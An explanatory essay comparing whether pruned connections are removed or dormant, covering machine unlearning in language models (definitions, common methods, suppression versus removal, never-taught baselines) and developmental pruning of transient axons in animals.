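# Are pruned connections removed or only dormant? Transient axons, pruned neural networks and machine unlearning

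## What would it mean for a connection or a piece of knowledge to be gone?

Pruning eliminates connections from a network that has already formed. In developing animals, it removes axon branches and synapses. In artificial neural networks, engineers set chosen weights or whole neurons to zero, usually to make the network smaller. Machine unlearning, a newer technique with a related aim, changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. After any of these processes, the connection or knowledge no longer has an effect. It may be absent, or it may be dormant, meaning that it is physically present, does not affect output, and can return to use without being rebuilt.

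A neuron, or nerve cell, receives most of its signals on short, tree-like extensions called dendrites and sends signals out along one long fibre, the axon. An axon can split into branches that run to different parts of the nervous system and form synapses there, the junctions at which one cell passes signals to another. Young neurons grow more branches than adult neurons keep. In newborn mammals, for example, neurons of the visual cortex have branches in the spinal cord that they later lose. A long branch that forms during development and is absent in the adult, while its neuron survives, is called a transient projection. It can disappear by degeneration, in which the branch breaks into fragments that other cells clear away, or by retraction, in which the tip withdraws towards the parent axon and leaves no fragments. Whether such a branch is gone is a question of anatomy, namely whether that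 piece of axon is still there, and answering it can take careful work.

An artificial neural network is a calculation described in the same vocabulary. Its units, also called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. A language model is a large network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training sets the weights. A loss function L measures how badly the model predicts the training text, and gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step that way: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this many times produces a trained model. Fine-tuning continues the procedure on a smaller, more specific set of texts.

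In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12. He then fine-tuned two small language models on sentences about 108 of them until the models completed the sentences correctly. Suppose one of the 108 is Hanna Orbeck, from Lisbon. After fine-tuning, the model continues "Hanna Orbeck was born in the city of" with "Lisbon". Somebody now wants to remove that fact, but no single weight holds it, because training adjusts many weights slightly and the same weights serve other facts. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast this with a database, where an operator can delete one entry. Nobody can cleanly find and delete one training example in a model's weights. "Gone" therefore needs a different definition for knowledge than for an axon branch.

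### Machine unlearning

The usual definition works by comparison. Let θ be the weights of the trained model, D its training data, F the forget set (the data whose influence is to go) and A the training algorithm. The goal, as *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives it in slightly different notation, is

Unlearn(θ, F) ≈ A(D ∖ F).

The right-hand side is the model that the same algorithm would have produced from D without F. The retain set, R, is the data whose influence should stay. In the example, F contains the sentences about Hanna Orbeck and R contains the sentences about everybody else.

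The sign ≈ needs a careful definition because training involves chance. For instance, the order of the examples varies from run to run, so the same data yield a slightly different model each time. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define exact unlearning over many possible runs. The unlearned models must have the same probability distribution as models retrained on D ∖ F, which is very rarely attainable at scale. Their approximate version requires the distance between the two distributions to be at most a fixed tolerance τ, under a fixed measure that can compare weights or behaviour. In either case, the baseline is retraining without F.

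Privacy was the original motive for machine unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. Matheson's *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure* reports that this is one of the most frequently exercised rights under the regulation. Bogen and colleagues point out that it is still debated whether the right extends to trained models. If a developer broke the rules on personal data during development, regulators' measures can include ordering it to erase part or all of a dataset or to retrain the model, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS of an opinion by the European Data Protection Board.

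The second and third motives for unlearning, copyright and dangerous knowledge, fit the definition less well. A rights holder may want a model to stop reproducing a song or book without knowing which documents, quotations and near-duplicates in a trillion-token collection are responsible. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha and Allouah, 2026) addresses this problem. For dangerous knowledge, there may be no list of documents to forget. A developer can leave out one paper on virus design, but a model's general grasp of how to make a toxic molecule comes from patterns across many harmless texts. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for cases with a precisely specified forget set, and use words such as suppression, editing or alignment for the rest. They accept looser use with qualifiers if researchers state the guarantee for each use. Most of the literature uses the term more loosely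 than that, and researchers apply the same methods to all three problems.

Retraining without the forget set satisfies the definition by construction, and researchers often call it the gold standard. But it usually takes too much computation, because it discards all the computation that went into the existing model, and thousands of people may send deletion requests, each requiring another run. Developers could handle requests in batches, as Bogen and colleagues note, but they would still have to retrain many times. An older alternative divides the data into shards in advance, trains a separate sub-model on each, and retrains only the sub-models that saw the unwanted data. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge this rarely practical for modern language models because it needs much more storage and a special training pipeline from the start.

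### The common methods

Most methods therefore begin with the finished model and fine-tune it. Four of them recur throughout the literature.

- **Gradient ascent** runs training in reverse on the forget set: each step changes the weights so as to raise the loss on "Lisbon" where training had lowered it. Lizzo and Heck describe it as notoriously unstable in large models, with frequent damage to unrelated abilities.
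- **Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set to hold that damage down. In the form that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tested, it minimises −L(F, w) + L(R, w), so the loss goes up on Hanna Orbeck and down on everybody else.
- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** compares the probability that the current model gives to the unwanted answer with the probability that the original model gave it, and pushes the first below the second. The push weakens as the gap widens, so the model deteriorates much more slowly than under gradient ascent.
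- **Representation misdirection (RMU)** acts on activations inside the network and not directly on the answer. It pushes the activations that forget data produce towards a random vector and, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, keeps those for retain data close to the original model's.

None of the four objectives contains a term for the distance to a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression because they lower the likelihood of certain outputs, and RMU as obfuscation because it scrambles internal signals. These labels describe what a method is designed to do. A method designed to change only the output might still destroy the fact, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does. Pruning differs from all four because it ordinarily removes weights to compress a network, without selecting them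 by the knowledge they carry.

### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose one of these methods has run and the model no longer completes the sentence with "Lisbon". One possibility is removal, where the model's internals and outputs concerning Hanna Orbeck no longer differ from those of a model whose training data never included her name. Another is suppression, where the model still encodes the link between Hanna Orbeck and Lisbon, for instance in the activations of its lower layers, but the link no longer reaches the output.

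The third outcome is removal followed by learning again from new data. After the fact was removed, a later round of training included a new text that gives Hanna Orbeck's birth city, and the model now names Lisbon again. An observer who knew only that the model had stopped giving the city and then recovered could not tell whether it had relearned a removed fact or whether later training had made a suppressed one accessible again.

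The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle level between suppression and true forgetting, at which unlearning has weakened the knowledge inside the model without eliminating it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) instead classifies forgetting by recovery, calling it reversible if brief further training brings performance on the forget set almost back to its original level. This criterion is practical, but it has to exclude the third outcome, in which a model regains a fact because somebody taught it again.

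Kaleem's experiment shows that a model's failure to give a fact is weak evidence that the fact is gone. He ran NPO on only the upper layers of his models and froze everything below, so he knew that the facts were suppressed. In one version of the smaller, 12-layer model, only the last layer could change. For any given input, the activations below it were identical to those of the model that knew all the cities, so whatever those layers had encoded was still there. Yet the models stopped giving the answers. Kaleem then measured how well their answers distinguished them from models that had never learned the facts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The results were between 0.51 and 0.58, and rewording the questions did not help to tell the models apart.

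Rewording sometimes exposes suppression in other settings. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a controlled study by Microsoft Research, found that models could appear to have forgotten on standard tests but not when the researchers changed the questions or used strategic prompts. Failing to find a prompt that works doesn't settle whether the knowledge is gone, because the next one might work.

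A correct answer is ambiguous too. A model that has no information about Hanna Orbeck and picks at random from the 12 cities will choose Lisbon about once in 12 tries. If the fact also appears in documents outside the forget set, a retrained model may state it confidently, which is correct under the definition above. The user may also have put the information into the prompt. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records that could still infer that person's health status by combining details in the question with patterns learned from similar people. A test that counts right answers would also give a perfect score for forgetting to a model that refuses every question about Hanna Orbeck, although a model without the fact would have no reason to refuse and would probably guess.

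### The never-taught model

A comparison with a never-taught model, one trained in the same way but without the forget set, distinguishes the outcomes. Kaleem built his from the same starting model, with the same number of passes through the data, but left out every sentence about the 48 people to be forgotten. This reduced the training set from 972 records to 540. The resulting model gave the right city for 2 to 6 percent of those people, no better than guessing. An unlearned model should reproduce this behaviour rather than score exactly zero.

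The comparison also applies after further training. If an unlearned model and a never-taught one are both fine-tuned on texts that do not contain the forgotten fact, the never-taught model should still be unable to name the city Hanna Orbeck comes from. If the unlearned model starts to answer "Lisbon", the answer cannot have come from the new texts, so some of the old knowledge must have survived. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content in such training, whereas a retrained model ideally would not. Tests of activations or relearning speed also need a never-taught model for comparison.

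One never-taught model is not quite enough for comparison, because two such models trained on identical data with different random seeds will give somewhat different probabilities to the same answer. Maini and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of scores over the forget set. Kaleem trained three never-taught models to see how much they differed from one another before interpreting any difference between them and an unlearned model.

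Someone must also decide what to leave out of the never-taught model's training data. This is easy with invented people, because the facts about them appear only in the researcher's own file, and it is the main reason so much of the evidence concerns fictional authors and made-up birthplaces. Real subjects are harder. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer who removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman still has to decide about photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Training a full never-taught version of the largest models is also usually impractical. Yoon and colleagues recommend declaring a substitute in that case, such as the last version of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set, or a retraining study on a smaller model.

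## Are the transient axons of the developing brain removed, or only hidden?

Most of the evidence about transient axons comes from the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the cerebral cortex. In the 1970s anatomists began to map it with retrograde tracers, substances that an axon takes up near its far end and carries back to its cell body. They injected a tracer into the cortex of one hemisphere and later searched the other hemisphere for labelled cell bodies. A labelled cell must have had an axon that reached the injection site. *Development and plasticity of the corpus callosum* (De León Reyes, Bragg-Gonzalo and Nieto, 2020) reviews these experiments, which found more neurons with callosal axons in young animals than in adults, in every area of the cortex where adults have them.

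The anatomist Innocenti reported in 1981 that the callosal axons of the visual cortex in young kittens come from the whole of each visual area. Over the first two months of life, the zone they come from shrinks to the limited parts of each area found in adult cats.

There were three plausible explanations for the missing label. The extra neurons might have died, as many neurons do during normal development, including in the retina. They might have survived but lost the branch that crossed the callosum. Or the branch might have remained but stopped carrying tracer, because its tip no longer took the tracer up or because transport along the branch had failed. Only in this third case would the adult brain contain a hidden connection. A single tracer cannot distinguish the three cases, because the cell body is unlabelled in all of them.

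### Marking a neuron before its branch disappears

The solution was to use two fluorescent dyes, one of which lasts for weeks inside a cell. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Inject the lasting dye into one hemisphere of a newborn animal, while the extra branches are still there. The axons carry it back and it marks their cell bodies in the opposite hemisphere.
2. Wait until the callosal projection has shrunk to its adult extent.
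3. Inject a dye of another colour, either at the original site or in a different region that the same neurons might reach.
4. Allow time for transport, then look at the marked cells under a fluorescence microscope.

If the neurons had died, the cells marked in the newborn would be missing. After two injections at the same site, a cell that contains both dyes has kept its callosal branch, while a cell that contains only the early dye is alive, but the later dye did not reach it through that branch. A later injection into the cell's own hemisphere instead shows where else the surviving neuron sends its axon.

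O'Leary, Stanfield and Cowan (1981), in *Evidence that the early postnatal restriction of the cells of origin*, applied two dyes to the parietal cortex of rats, a region towards the top and back of the brain. Many of the neurons they could label from the opposite hemisphere soon after birth were still there well after the callosal projection had become restricted. They concluded that the restriction was mainly due to neurons losing axon branches, by withdrawal or degeneration. Some neurons may also have died. Ivy and Killackey (1982), in *Ontogenetic changes in the projections of neocortical neurons*, likewise found that rat neurons could lose their callosal branch and survive with connections in their own hemisphere. Later work found the same pattern well beyond the callosum. In a general review, Luo and O'Leary (2005) describe the elimination of axons and branches without loss of the parent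 neuron as a normal part of nervous system development.

### What the surviving neurons connect to

A neuron that has lost its callosal branch may have no long connections left, or it may have had another long branch all along. Innocenti, Clarke and Kraftsik (1986), in *Interchange of callosal and association projections in the developing visual cortex*, investigated this in the cat's primary visual cortex (area 17). They injected a lasting dye, Fast Blue, into areas 17 and 18 of the opposite hemisphere on one of the first five days after birth. The neurons that took it up were still blue in the second month, although they had eliminated their callosal axons. The researchers then injected a second dye, Diamidino Yellow, into areas 17 and 18 of the neurons' own hemisphere, and 15 to 20 percent of the blue neurons took it up.

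The other 80 to 85 percent had not died, since they still contained Fast Blue. Some may have had only short local axons, and others may have had axons that the second injection missed, because an injection covers only part of an area. The 15 to 20 percent is therefore better treated as a minimum. At least the neurons in this 15 to 20 percent could still carry dye back along an axon in the second month, so a general failure of transport cannot explain why the callosal label disappears. Transport may still have failed in the callosal branch alone.

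The connections within the hemisphere were selective. Injections of Diamidino Yellow into six other visual areas that receive axons from area 17 relabelled few or none of the blue neurons. Some neurons in area 17 had first sent an axon to PMLS, a more distant visual area in the opposite hemisphere. Later injections into areas 17 and 18 in their own hemisphere relabelled these neurons too, but injections into PMLS in that hemisphere did not. So these neurons had not simply exchanged a target in one hemisphere for the matching target in the other.

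Around birth, many of the transiently callosal neurons already had a forked axon, with one branch to the opposite hemisphere and one to area 18 on their own side. Innocenti and his co-workers added a third dye to follow these cells. Near birth they injected Fast Blue across the midline and fluorescent latex beads into area 18 on the near side, and in the second month they injected Diamidino Yellow into the same near-side area. Some neurons contained all three, so they had both branches near birth and still had the near-side one after the callosal one had gone. The experiment could not rule out that other neurons grew their connection to area 18 only after losing the callosal branch, and Innocenti, Clarke and Kraftsik caution that double and triple labelling is hard to quantify.

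Monkeys go through a similar change before birth, at least in the postcentral gyrus, the strip of cortex that receives signals about touch. In *Ontogenetic change in the distribution of callosal projection neurons* (1986), Killackey and Chalupa described it in five fetuses between embryonic days 108 and 133 of a pregnancy that lasts about 165 days. Neurons with callosal axons at first form a continuous band along the gyrus, but gaps later appear in the band. The gaps appeared at about the time axons from the other hemisphere were growing into the cortical layers. That timing did not establish what had happened to the neurons in the gaps.

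Chalupa and Killackey (1989), in *Process elimination underlies ontogenetic change in the distribution of callosal projection neurons*, therefore used two dyes. They injected Fast Blue into the whole postcentral gyrus of one hemisphere and a second dye into the rear part of the same gyrus in the other hemisphere. They then examined the front part of that second gyrus. A neuron there that contained both dyes had one branch crossing the callosum and another running to the rear of its own gyrus. They found many double-labelled neurons in fetuses that were injected by day 110 and lived another four weeks, but very few in fetuses injected on day 135.

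The comparison used different animals, so nobody watched a given neuron lose its branch. But the ages make it unlikely that the neurons with two branches had died. A fetus injected on day 110 and examined four weeks later had reached day 138, slightly past the age at which the older group received its dyes. Neurons that once had two branches were therefore still alive at an age when hardly any neurons had both.

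### Counting the axons

All these experiments depend on axons taking up and carrying dye. If axons stopped doing this when they matured, a neuron with an intact callosal branch would look the same as one without it. Counting axons under an electron microscope avoids this problem, because each axon appears as a small outline in a thin cross-section of the callosum, whether or not it transports anything. Anatomists count the outlines in samples and scale up to the whole cross-section.

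LaMantia and Rakic (1990), in *Axon overproduction and elimination in the corpus callosum of the developing rhesus monkey*, made such counts for monkeys of different ages. They estimated about 188 million callosal axons at birth and an average of 56 million in adults, so about 70 percent disappear after birth. The callosum loses about 80 million axons in the first three weeks, at 4.4 million a day, or roughly 50 a second. It then loses about half a million a day for roughly three months, until the number reaches the adult level.

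The axon count would not have fallen if the extra axons had stayed in place and only stopped carrying tracer. A count cannot show whether the parent neurons survived, because an axon is also lost when its neuron dies, but the dye experiments show that neurons outlive their callosal branches.

The two kinds of evidence from monkeys can both be right, although they seem to conflict about timing. The total number of callosal axons rose until birth, whereas Chalupa and Killackey inferred that neurons in the postcentral gyrus were already losing callosal branches in the fetus. The count shows only the net change across the whole callosum, so it can rise while one region loses axons if others add more. For the same reason, the fall from 188 million to 56 million gives only a minimum for the number of axons lost.

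### The axons that earlier tracers missed

Together, the results from the dyes and the counts were strong evidence, but they came from different species, ages and regions. A later study in mice tested, in a single population of cells, whether neurons survived while losing their transient axons. It also showed how misleading a tracer's results can be.

Neurons in layer 4 of the six-layered cortex are the standard example of cells with only local connections. Tracer injected into the cortex of one hemisphere labelled very few layer 4 neurons in the other at any age. Anatomists took this to mean that layer 4 neurons never grow callosal axons, which connect the two hemispheres, and that a neuron's type determines from the outset whether it will grow one.

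In *Transient callosal projections of L4 neurons are eliminated*, De León Reyes, Mederos and colleagues (2019) injected the tracer into the callosum itself, where every crossing axon has to pass. Earlier researchers had injected it into the grey matter, where cell bodies and most synapses are. An axon that crosses the midline but stops in the white matter underneath, or enters the grey matter only briefly, would probably not pick up the tracer there. With the callosal injections, nearly all layer 4 neurons in the part of the mouse cortex that receives signals from the whiskers took up the label on the third day after birth. By day 21, according to the 2020 review, fewer than 3 percent did. Decades earlier, Innocenti's group had labelled more neurons by injecting closer to the white matter, a clue that the injection site affected the count.

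So for years a false negative led researchers to miss a large population of axons that were physically present. It is reasonable to ask whether the low number in adults was also a false negative. De León Reyes, Mederos and colleagues themselves note that young axons might take up the tracer more readily than older ones, which acquire a fatty sheath called myelin, and that some tracer might pass from one neuron to another. A fall in the number of labelled cells could then exaggerate the loss of axons.

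They first measured the decline in three ways. Labelled neurons could fall as a share of all cell nuclei simply because other kinds of cells multiplied, so they also counted the labelled neurons within the whisker region. In three mice they injected tracer of one colour on day 5 and of another on day 30, and found that most of the neurons in layer 4 at day 30 had once had a callosal axon and no longer took up tracer through it. The three measures gave equivalent rates of loss. The two-colour result also rules out cell death as the explanation for those cells, but all three measures still depend on axons taking up tracer.

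In the decisive test for layer 4, the researchers genetically modified some of the layer's neurons before birth to make a green fluorescent protein, which spreads from the cell body into the axon. This different kind of label makes an axon visible even if the axon takes up nothing at its far end. On days 5 and 10, green axons crossed the callosum into the opposite hemisphere. By day 16 there were far fewer, and by day 30 very few. The number of green cell bodies was about the same at every age, so the neurons had survived the loss of these axons.

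They saw no major accumulation of broken green fragments during this period, and suggest that the axons retract or disassemble. They also reconstructed individual green neurons from slices taken at different ages. Many neurons had an axon that entered the white matter early on, but the proportion later fell sharply. The reconstructions matter because a count at the midline would miss a branch that had withdrawn only part of the way and left a long stump on its own side.

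It is less certain whether the same holds for every layer. Injections into the callosum suggested that most neurons in the other layers also grow a callosal axon, far more than earlier work had found, but De León Reyes, Mederos and colleagues say that these rates need confirmation by an independent method. The follow-up *Early fate diversification of radial glial progenitors during corticogenesis* (2026) also found early callosal axons in neurons of all cortical layers. It counted only labelled cells with a neuron-specific marker, so that a growing number of other cells could not dilute the result. However, its injections also went into the callosum, so the uncertainty about uptake applies to them too.

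The evidence is good enough to say that the callosal branches of layer 4 neurons are removed rather than dormant. To restore the connection, the neuron would have to grow a new branch across the midline. It may still be able to do this, but that wouldn't require the old branch to have survived. The loss is not inevitable, since some layer 4 neurons keep the branch into adulthood when sensory input is altered.

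### Long axons and silent synapses

Many of these axons had probably carried little or no signal. De León Reyes, Mederos and colleagues looked for clusters of synaptophysin, a protein found where an axon releases chemical signals. On day 10, nearly all the layer 4 axons in the opposite cortex lacked these clusters, although branches of layer 4 neurons on their own side had them. The layer 4 axons could reach the grey matter across the midline, but only a few did so at any one time, and they did not build up there as the lasting axons from layers 2 and 3 did.

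Innocenti had described something similar in kittens, whose callosal axons came from a much wider area than in adults but entered the grey matter mainly where adult cats have them. His later commentary, *The Target of Exuberant Projections in Development*, argues that in the cerebral cortex in general, axons that will survive enter the grey matter in large numbers and form synapses, while those that will disappear mostly stay in the white matter. It disputes Ribeiro Gomez and colleagues' 2019 account of how the two groups behave near their targets.

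Removal of a long axon is only one way a brain connection can stop working. A neuron can also keep its axon while individual synapses on it weaken or become silent. A silent synapse is physically present, but a signal arriving at it produces no response under ordinary conditions. Physiologists can expose some silent synapses by changing the voltage of the receiving cell, after which the same signal does produce a response. Anatomical tracing cannot distinguish silent synapses from working ones, because a retrograde dye can label a neuron whether its synapses are strong, weak or silent, and a count of axons at the midline does not include synapses.

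## How do degeneration and retraction differ, and what does each leave behind?

The callosal axons of layer 4 seem to disappear by retraction, but many other transient branches degenerate. The best-studied example of degeneration is in the fruit fly, and the classic example of retraction is at the junctions between nerves and muscles.

### Degeneration in the fruit fly

The mushroom body is a paired structure in the fly's brain that stores memories of smells. Some of its cells, the γ (gamma) neurons, work in both the larva and the adult fly but change shape in between. In the larva, the axon of a γ neuron forks into one branch that runs upwards and one that runs towards the midline. In the adult it has only a branch towards the midline. The change happens in the pupa, and Luo and O'Leary give its timetable in hours after the pupal case forms:

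- **4 to 6 hours:** the neuron's dendrites begin to fragment and its axon begins to swell.
- **8 to 12 hours:** both axon branches break into pieces, and the dendrite fragments disappear.
- **14 to 18 hours:** the remaining axon fragments disappear.
- **After 18 hours:** the axon grows again, but only towards the midline.

*Astrocytes Play a Key Role in Drosophila Mushroom Body Axon Pruning* gives a slightly different timetable, with the first visible fragmentation at about 6 hours and regrowth from 24 hours. By either timetable, the neuron dismantles both branches and starts growing a replacement within about a day.

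The earliest sign of degeneration is the breakdown of microtubules, protein tubes that stiffen an axon and serve as tracks for transport along it. The axon then breaks at many points without first shortening from the tip. Microtubules also break down first in the severed part of a cut axon. Luo and O'Leary caution that neither case establishes that the loss of microtubules causes the rest of the degeneration.

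Ecdysone, the hormone that drives metamorphosis, triggers a programme inside the neuron that prunes the branch, rather than leaving it to starve. When researchers disabled part of the ecdysone receptor in single γ neurons, those neurons kept their larval axons while their neighbours pruned normally. In a brain with no working receptor, restoring it in the γ neurons alone was enough to restore their pruning. Pruning also requires the neuron's system for destroying unwanted proteins. Neurons without it grew normal axons in the larva but failed to prune them.

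Glia, the supporting cells of the nervous system, engulf and digest the fragments. In the mushroom body, star-shaped glia called astrocytes do most of this. *Axonal chemokine-like Orion induces astrocyte infiltration and engulfment* describes flies with a mutation in the gene for a signal that passes from the γ axons to astrocytes. All 100 adult mushroom bodies examined were abnormal, with a lot of debris and some upward branches that had never broken up. At 24 hours, these flies had fewer intact branches than flies whose neurons could not start pruning. Astrocytes therefore seem to help break up the branches as well as clear the debris, although the neuron can do much of the breaking up without them.

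The debris in these flies is a physical trace of the old branch, but it isn't a dormant connection, because a row of separate fragments cannot carry a signal.

The neurons themselves survive. Lin (2023), in *The making of the Drosophila mushroom body*, reports that the mushroom body's stem cells produce about 95 γ neurons in the embryo. If researchers kill those stem cells in newly hatched larvae, so that no later neurons form, the adult mushroom body still has a similar number of neurons. Lin concludes that all the embryonic γ neurons survive to adulthood.

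The hour-by-hour images show that the γ neuron destroyed its larval branch towards the midline and grew another. Comparing only the larva and the adult could wrongly suggest that the original branch had persisted, because both have a γ branch running towards the midline.

### Retraction at the nerve-muscle junction

In an adult mammal, a typical muscle fibre receives signals from a single motor neuron, whose axon runs from the spinal cord to the muscle. Earlier in development, axons from two or more motor neurons share each fibre's junction. One axon's connection gradually weakens while another's strengthens. The weakening axon withdraws its ending and then the branch leading to it. Time-lapse images show the remaining axon quickly occupying the vacated sites on the muscle, which strengthens its connection further. If no axon occupies a site, the muscle soon loses the receptors there.

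The branch is gone, and the site where it made contact has either been taken over by another axon or lost its receptors. The neuron survives and may keep other junctions, because each motor axon has many branches that can connect to muscle fibres.

Robinson (2012), in *Axons Compete for Neuromuscular Junctions*, lists three explanations for why a junction loses all but one of its axons. Axons might leave at random, properties of the neuron and muscle might fix the outcome in advance, or the axons might compete. Turney and Lichtman (2012), in *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo*, tested the third explanation in living animals. They used a laser to remove the axon that looked most likely to keep the junction and followed the weaker one. Robinson reports that the weaker axon then kept the junction.

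That result shows that the weaker axon's fate is not fixed in advance, and that an axon being eliminated is still viable and can recover if circumstances change. But the axon was still at the junction when the competing axon disappeared, so Turney and Lichtman had prevented a loss rather than restored a branch that had already gone.

Retracting axons can leave fragments behind. Luo and O'Leary mention in their review a study in which retreating motor axons shed small membrane-wrapped packets, called axosomes, which the surrounding glia engulfed. Boulanger, Farge and colleagues (2012), in *Drosophila Motor Neuron Retraction during Metamorphosis*, found similar shedding in fly pupae, where motor neurons withdraw from the muscles of the larva. They stained the neurons' outer membrane and found that the perimeter of the axon's ending on one muscle shrank from about 225 micrometres at 2 hours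 into the pupal stage to 95 at 8 hours. Over the first 6 hours, the average number of loose particles around the ending rose from 18 to 119, and other markers showed that these particles came from the neuron.

Boulanger and colleagues still call this retraction, because they never saw a break in the membrane of the parent axon. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the axon stays in one piece while it shortens, and a little debris near the tip is compatible with retraction.

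### Both processes in one tissue

Most evidence about pruning in the mammalian brain comes from tissue preserved at different ages, so researchers had to infer what happened in between. Portera-Cailliau, Weimer and colleagues (2005), in *Diverse Modes of Axon Elaboration in the Developing Neocortex*, watched individual axons in living mice during the first three weeks after birth. The mice made a green fluorescent protein in a small number of neurons. The researchers replaced a piece of skull with a glass window and imaged the same axons repeatedly under a microscope, in some cases for up to two weeks.

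They followed two kinds of axon in the outermost layer of the cortex. One kind came from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain that passes sensory signals to the cortex. The other came from Cajal-Retzius cells, neurons that form early in development and lie entirely within that layer.

Retraction was common in both kinds of axon. Between one imaging session and the next, about 35 percent of the axon tips had shortened and 65 percent had grown. One branch of an axon could grow while another shortened. Some thalamic tips pulled back and then grew out again in a slightly different direction, so retraction in a young axon is not always permanent. The researchers found no fluorescent debris behind retracting tips, even in images taken at short intervals.

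Degeneration was rarer, affecting fewer than 5 percent of the fluorescent axons. It occurred only in thalamic axons, and only between the fourth and ninth days after birth. In less than 12 hours, the axon became beaded and swollen, its branches separated from the main shaft, and the shaft broke into small fragments. The debris disappeared within another 24 to 48 hours, presumably because glia removed it.

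Degenerating axons also lost more length than retracting ones, an average of 782 micrometres compared with 81 when adjusted to a 24-hour interval. The 782 figure is a minimum because the damage often continued deeper than the microscope could reach.

Opening the skull might have injured the axons. To check, Portera-Cailliau and colleagues examined mice that had not had the operation, and found fragmented axons at the same ages and about as often. Whether the neurons survived is less certain, because their cell bodies lay too deep to see. The researchers argue that cell death is unlikely to have caused the fragmentation, since most natural cell death in the mouse thalamus happens before birth. This argument is reasonable but indirect, and the fly provides better evidence that a neuron can survive after its axon fragments.

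### Does the length of a branch determine how it disappears?

Luo and O'Leary propose as a general rule that small-scale elimination typically happens by retraction, while large-scale elimination appears to happen mainly by degeneration. The live images from mouse cortex fit this rule well, as do the neurons of layer 5, which connect the cortex to the brainstem and spinal cord. A layer 5 neuron first sends an axon towards the spinal cord and later grows side branches to targets along the way. In rats, neurons in the visual areas then lose the whole spinal segment of the axon, often more than 5 millimetres, back to the point where a lasting side branch leaves for the brainstem. Labelled axons that were disappearing looked beaded and broken along their length.

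Luo and O'Leary also argue that degeneration is the likelier way to remove many millimetres of axon quickly, but the broken appearance of the axons is stronger evidence for degeneration, because retraction might also be fast enough. The fastest thalamic tips that Portera-Cailliau and colleagues measured moved at about 35 micrometres an hour. If a tip could keep up that pace, an axon could withdraw by 5 millimetres in six days, and layer 5 neurons lose their surplus branches over the second and third weeks after birth.

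One tract in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, does not seem to fit the rule. Neurons called granule cells send their axons through the hippocampus in two bundles, a main one and a smaller one underneath, the infrapyramidal tract. In mice, these cells dismantle the smaller bundle over the first two months of life. Riccomagno and Kolodkin (2015), in *Sculpting Neural Circuits by Axon and Dendrite Pruning*, count this as large-scale pruning because it removes long axons in a regular pattern. The rule therefore predicts degeneration, but they class the loss as retraction.

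The evidence for retraction is that researchers found no sign of degeneration in the brain, and that semaphorins, proteins that repel growing axons, made hippocampal axons shorten in culture. Mice that lack a receptor for these proteins fail to prune the tract properly, which suggests that semaphorins are also involved in pruning in the living animal.

The lack of debris is the weaker part of this evidence. If fragments last only a day or two, as they did in the mouse cortex, and pruning is spread over weeks, little of the debris will be present at any one time. The same caution applies to the callosal axons of layer 4. Portera-Cailliau and colleagues describe retraction in the hippocampus as presumed, and mention that other researchers had seen hippocampal axons fragment in culture. Even so, semaphorins do cause retraction, and the tract is probably a real exception.

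"Large" is also relative. A γ neuron's branches are tiny by mammalian standards, but Luo and O'Leary count their loss as large-scale because the branches are long compared with the neuron and the fly's brain. The length of a missing branch allows a reasonable first guess about whether it degenerated or retracted, but the rule is best treated as a tendency.

The two processes may also share some molecular mechanisms. *Polyglutamylation of microtubules drives neuronal remodeling* reports that mice lacking an enzyme that attaches chains of the amino acid glutamate to microtubules failed to prune the infrapyramidal tract normally. Microtubules are therefore involved in a case of apparent retraction as well as in the degeneration of fly axons.

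### What remains after a branch has gone

Degeneration and retraction both remove the branch. A retracted branch no longer reaches its target, so the neuron would have to grow it again, just as it would after degeneration.

In either case, the neuron survives with its remaining branches. A layer 5 neuron in the visual cortex keeps its connections to the brainstem after losing the part of its axon that reaches the spinal cord. Most of the fly's motor neurons probably survive metamorphosis and connect to the adult's muscles.

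Luo and O'Leary describe an experiment in which researchers blocked a protein that represses a retraction pathway in mushroom body neurons, and the axon branches withdrew. Luo and O'Leary infer that mature neurons keep a working retraction pathway but normally repress it, perhaps so that they can change their connections after learning or injury.

In ordinary pruning, a branch is closest to dormant in the short period between losing its synapses and disappearing. Riccomagno and Kolodkin note that neurons usually eliminate synapses before they prune the axon. For instance, axons from the visual cortex to the spinal cord form synapses there and lose them in the second week after birth, and then degenerate. A branch that has lost its synapses may not pass on signals, and it would have to rebuild them to become useful again.

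A neuron can also change its connections without losing a branch. *Neural Circuit Remodeling* (Liu, Alexander and Francis, 2024) reviews how certain motor neurons do this in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Shortly after hatching, these neurons send signals to muscles on the worm's underside. Over about 10 hours, they remove those outputs and build new ones on the upper side, partly from the same material. The neurons' shape does not obviously change, so looking only at their branches would not reveal that the old connections had gone.

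### Preventing a loss

Several experiments have stopped neurons from eliminating a normally transient branch, producing adult animals that still have it.

Layer 5 neurons in the visual areas of mice normally lose their axon to the spinal cord, and this loss depends on the gene Otx1. The Otx1 protein moves into the cell nucleus, where it can switch other genes on or off, at about the time layer 5 neurons prune their axons. In adult mice without Otx1, layer 5 neurons in the visual areas still have their axon to the spinal cord.

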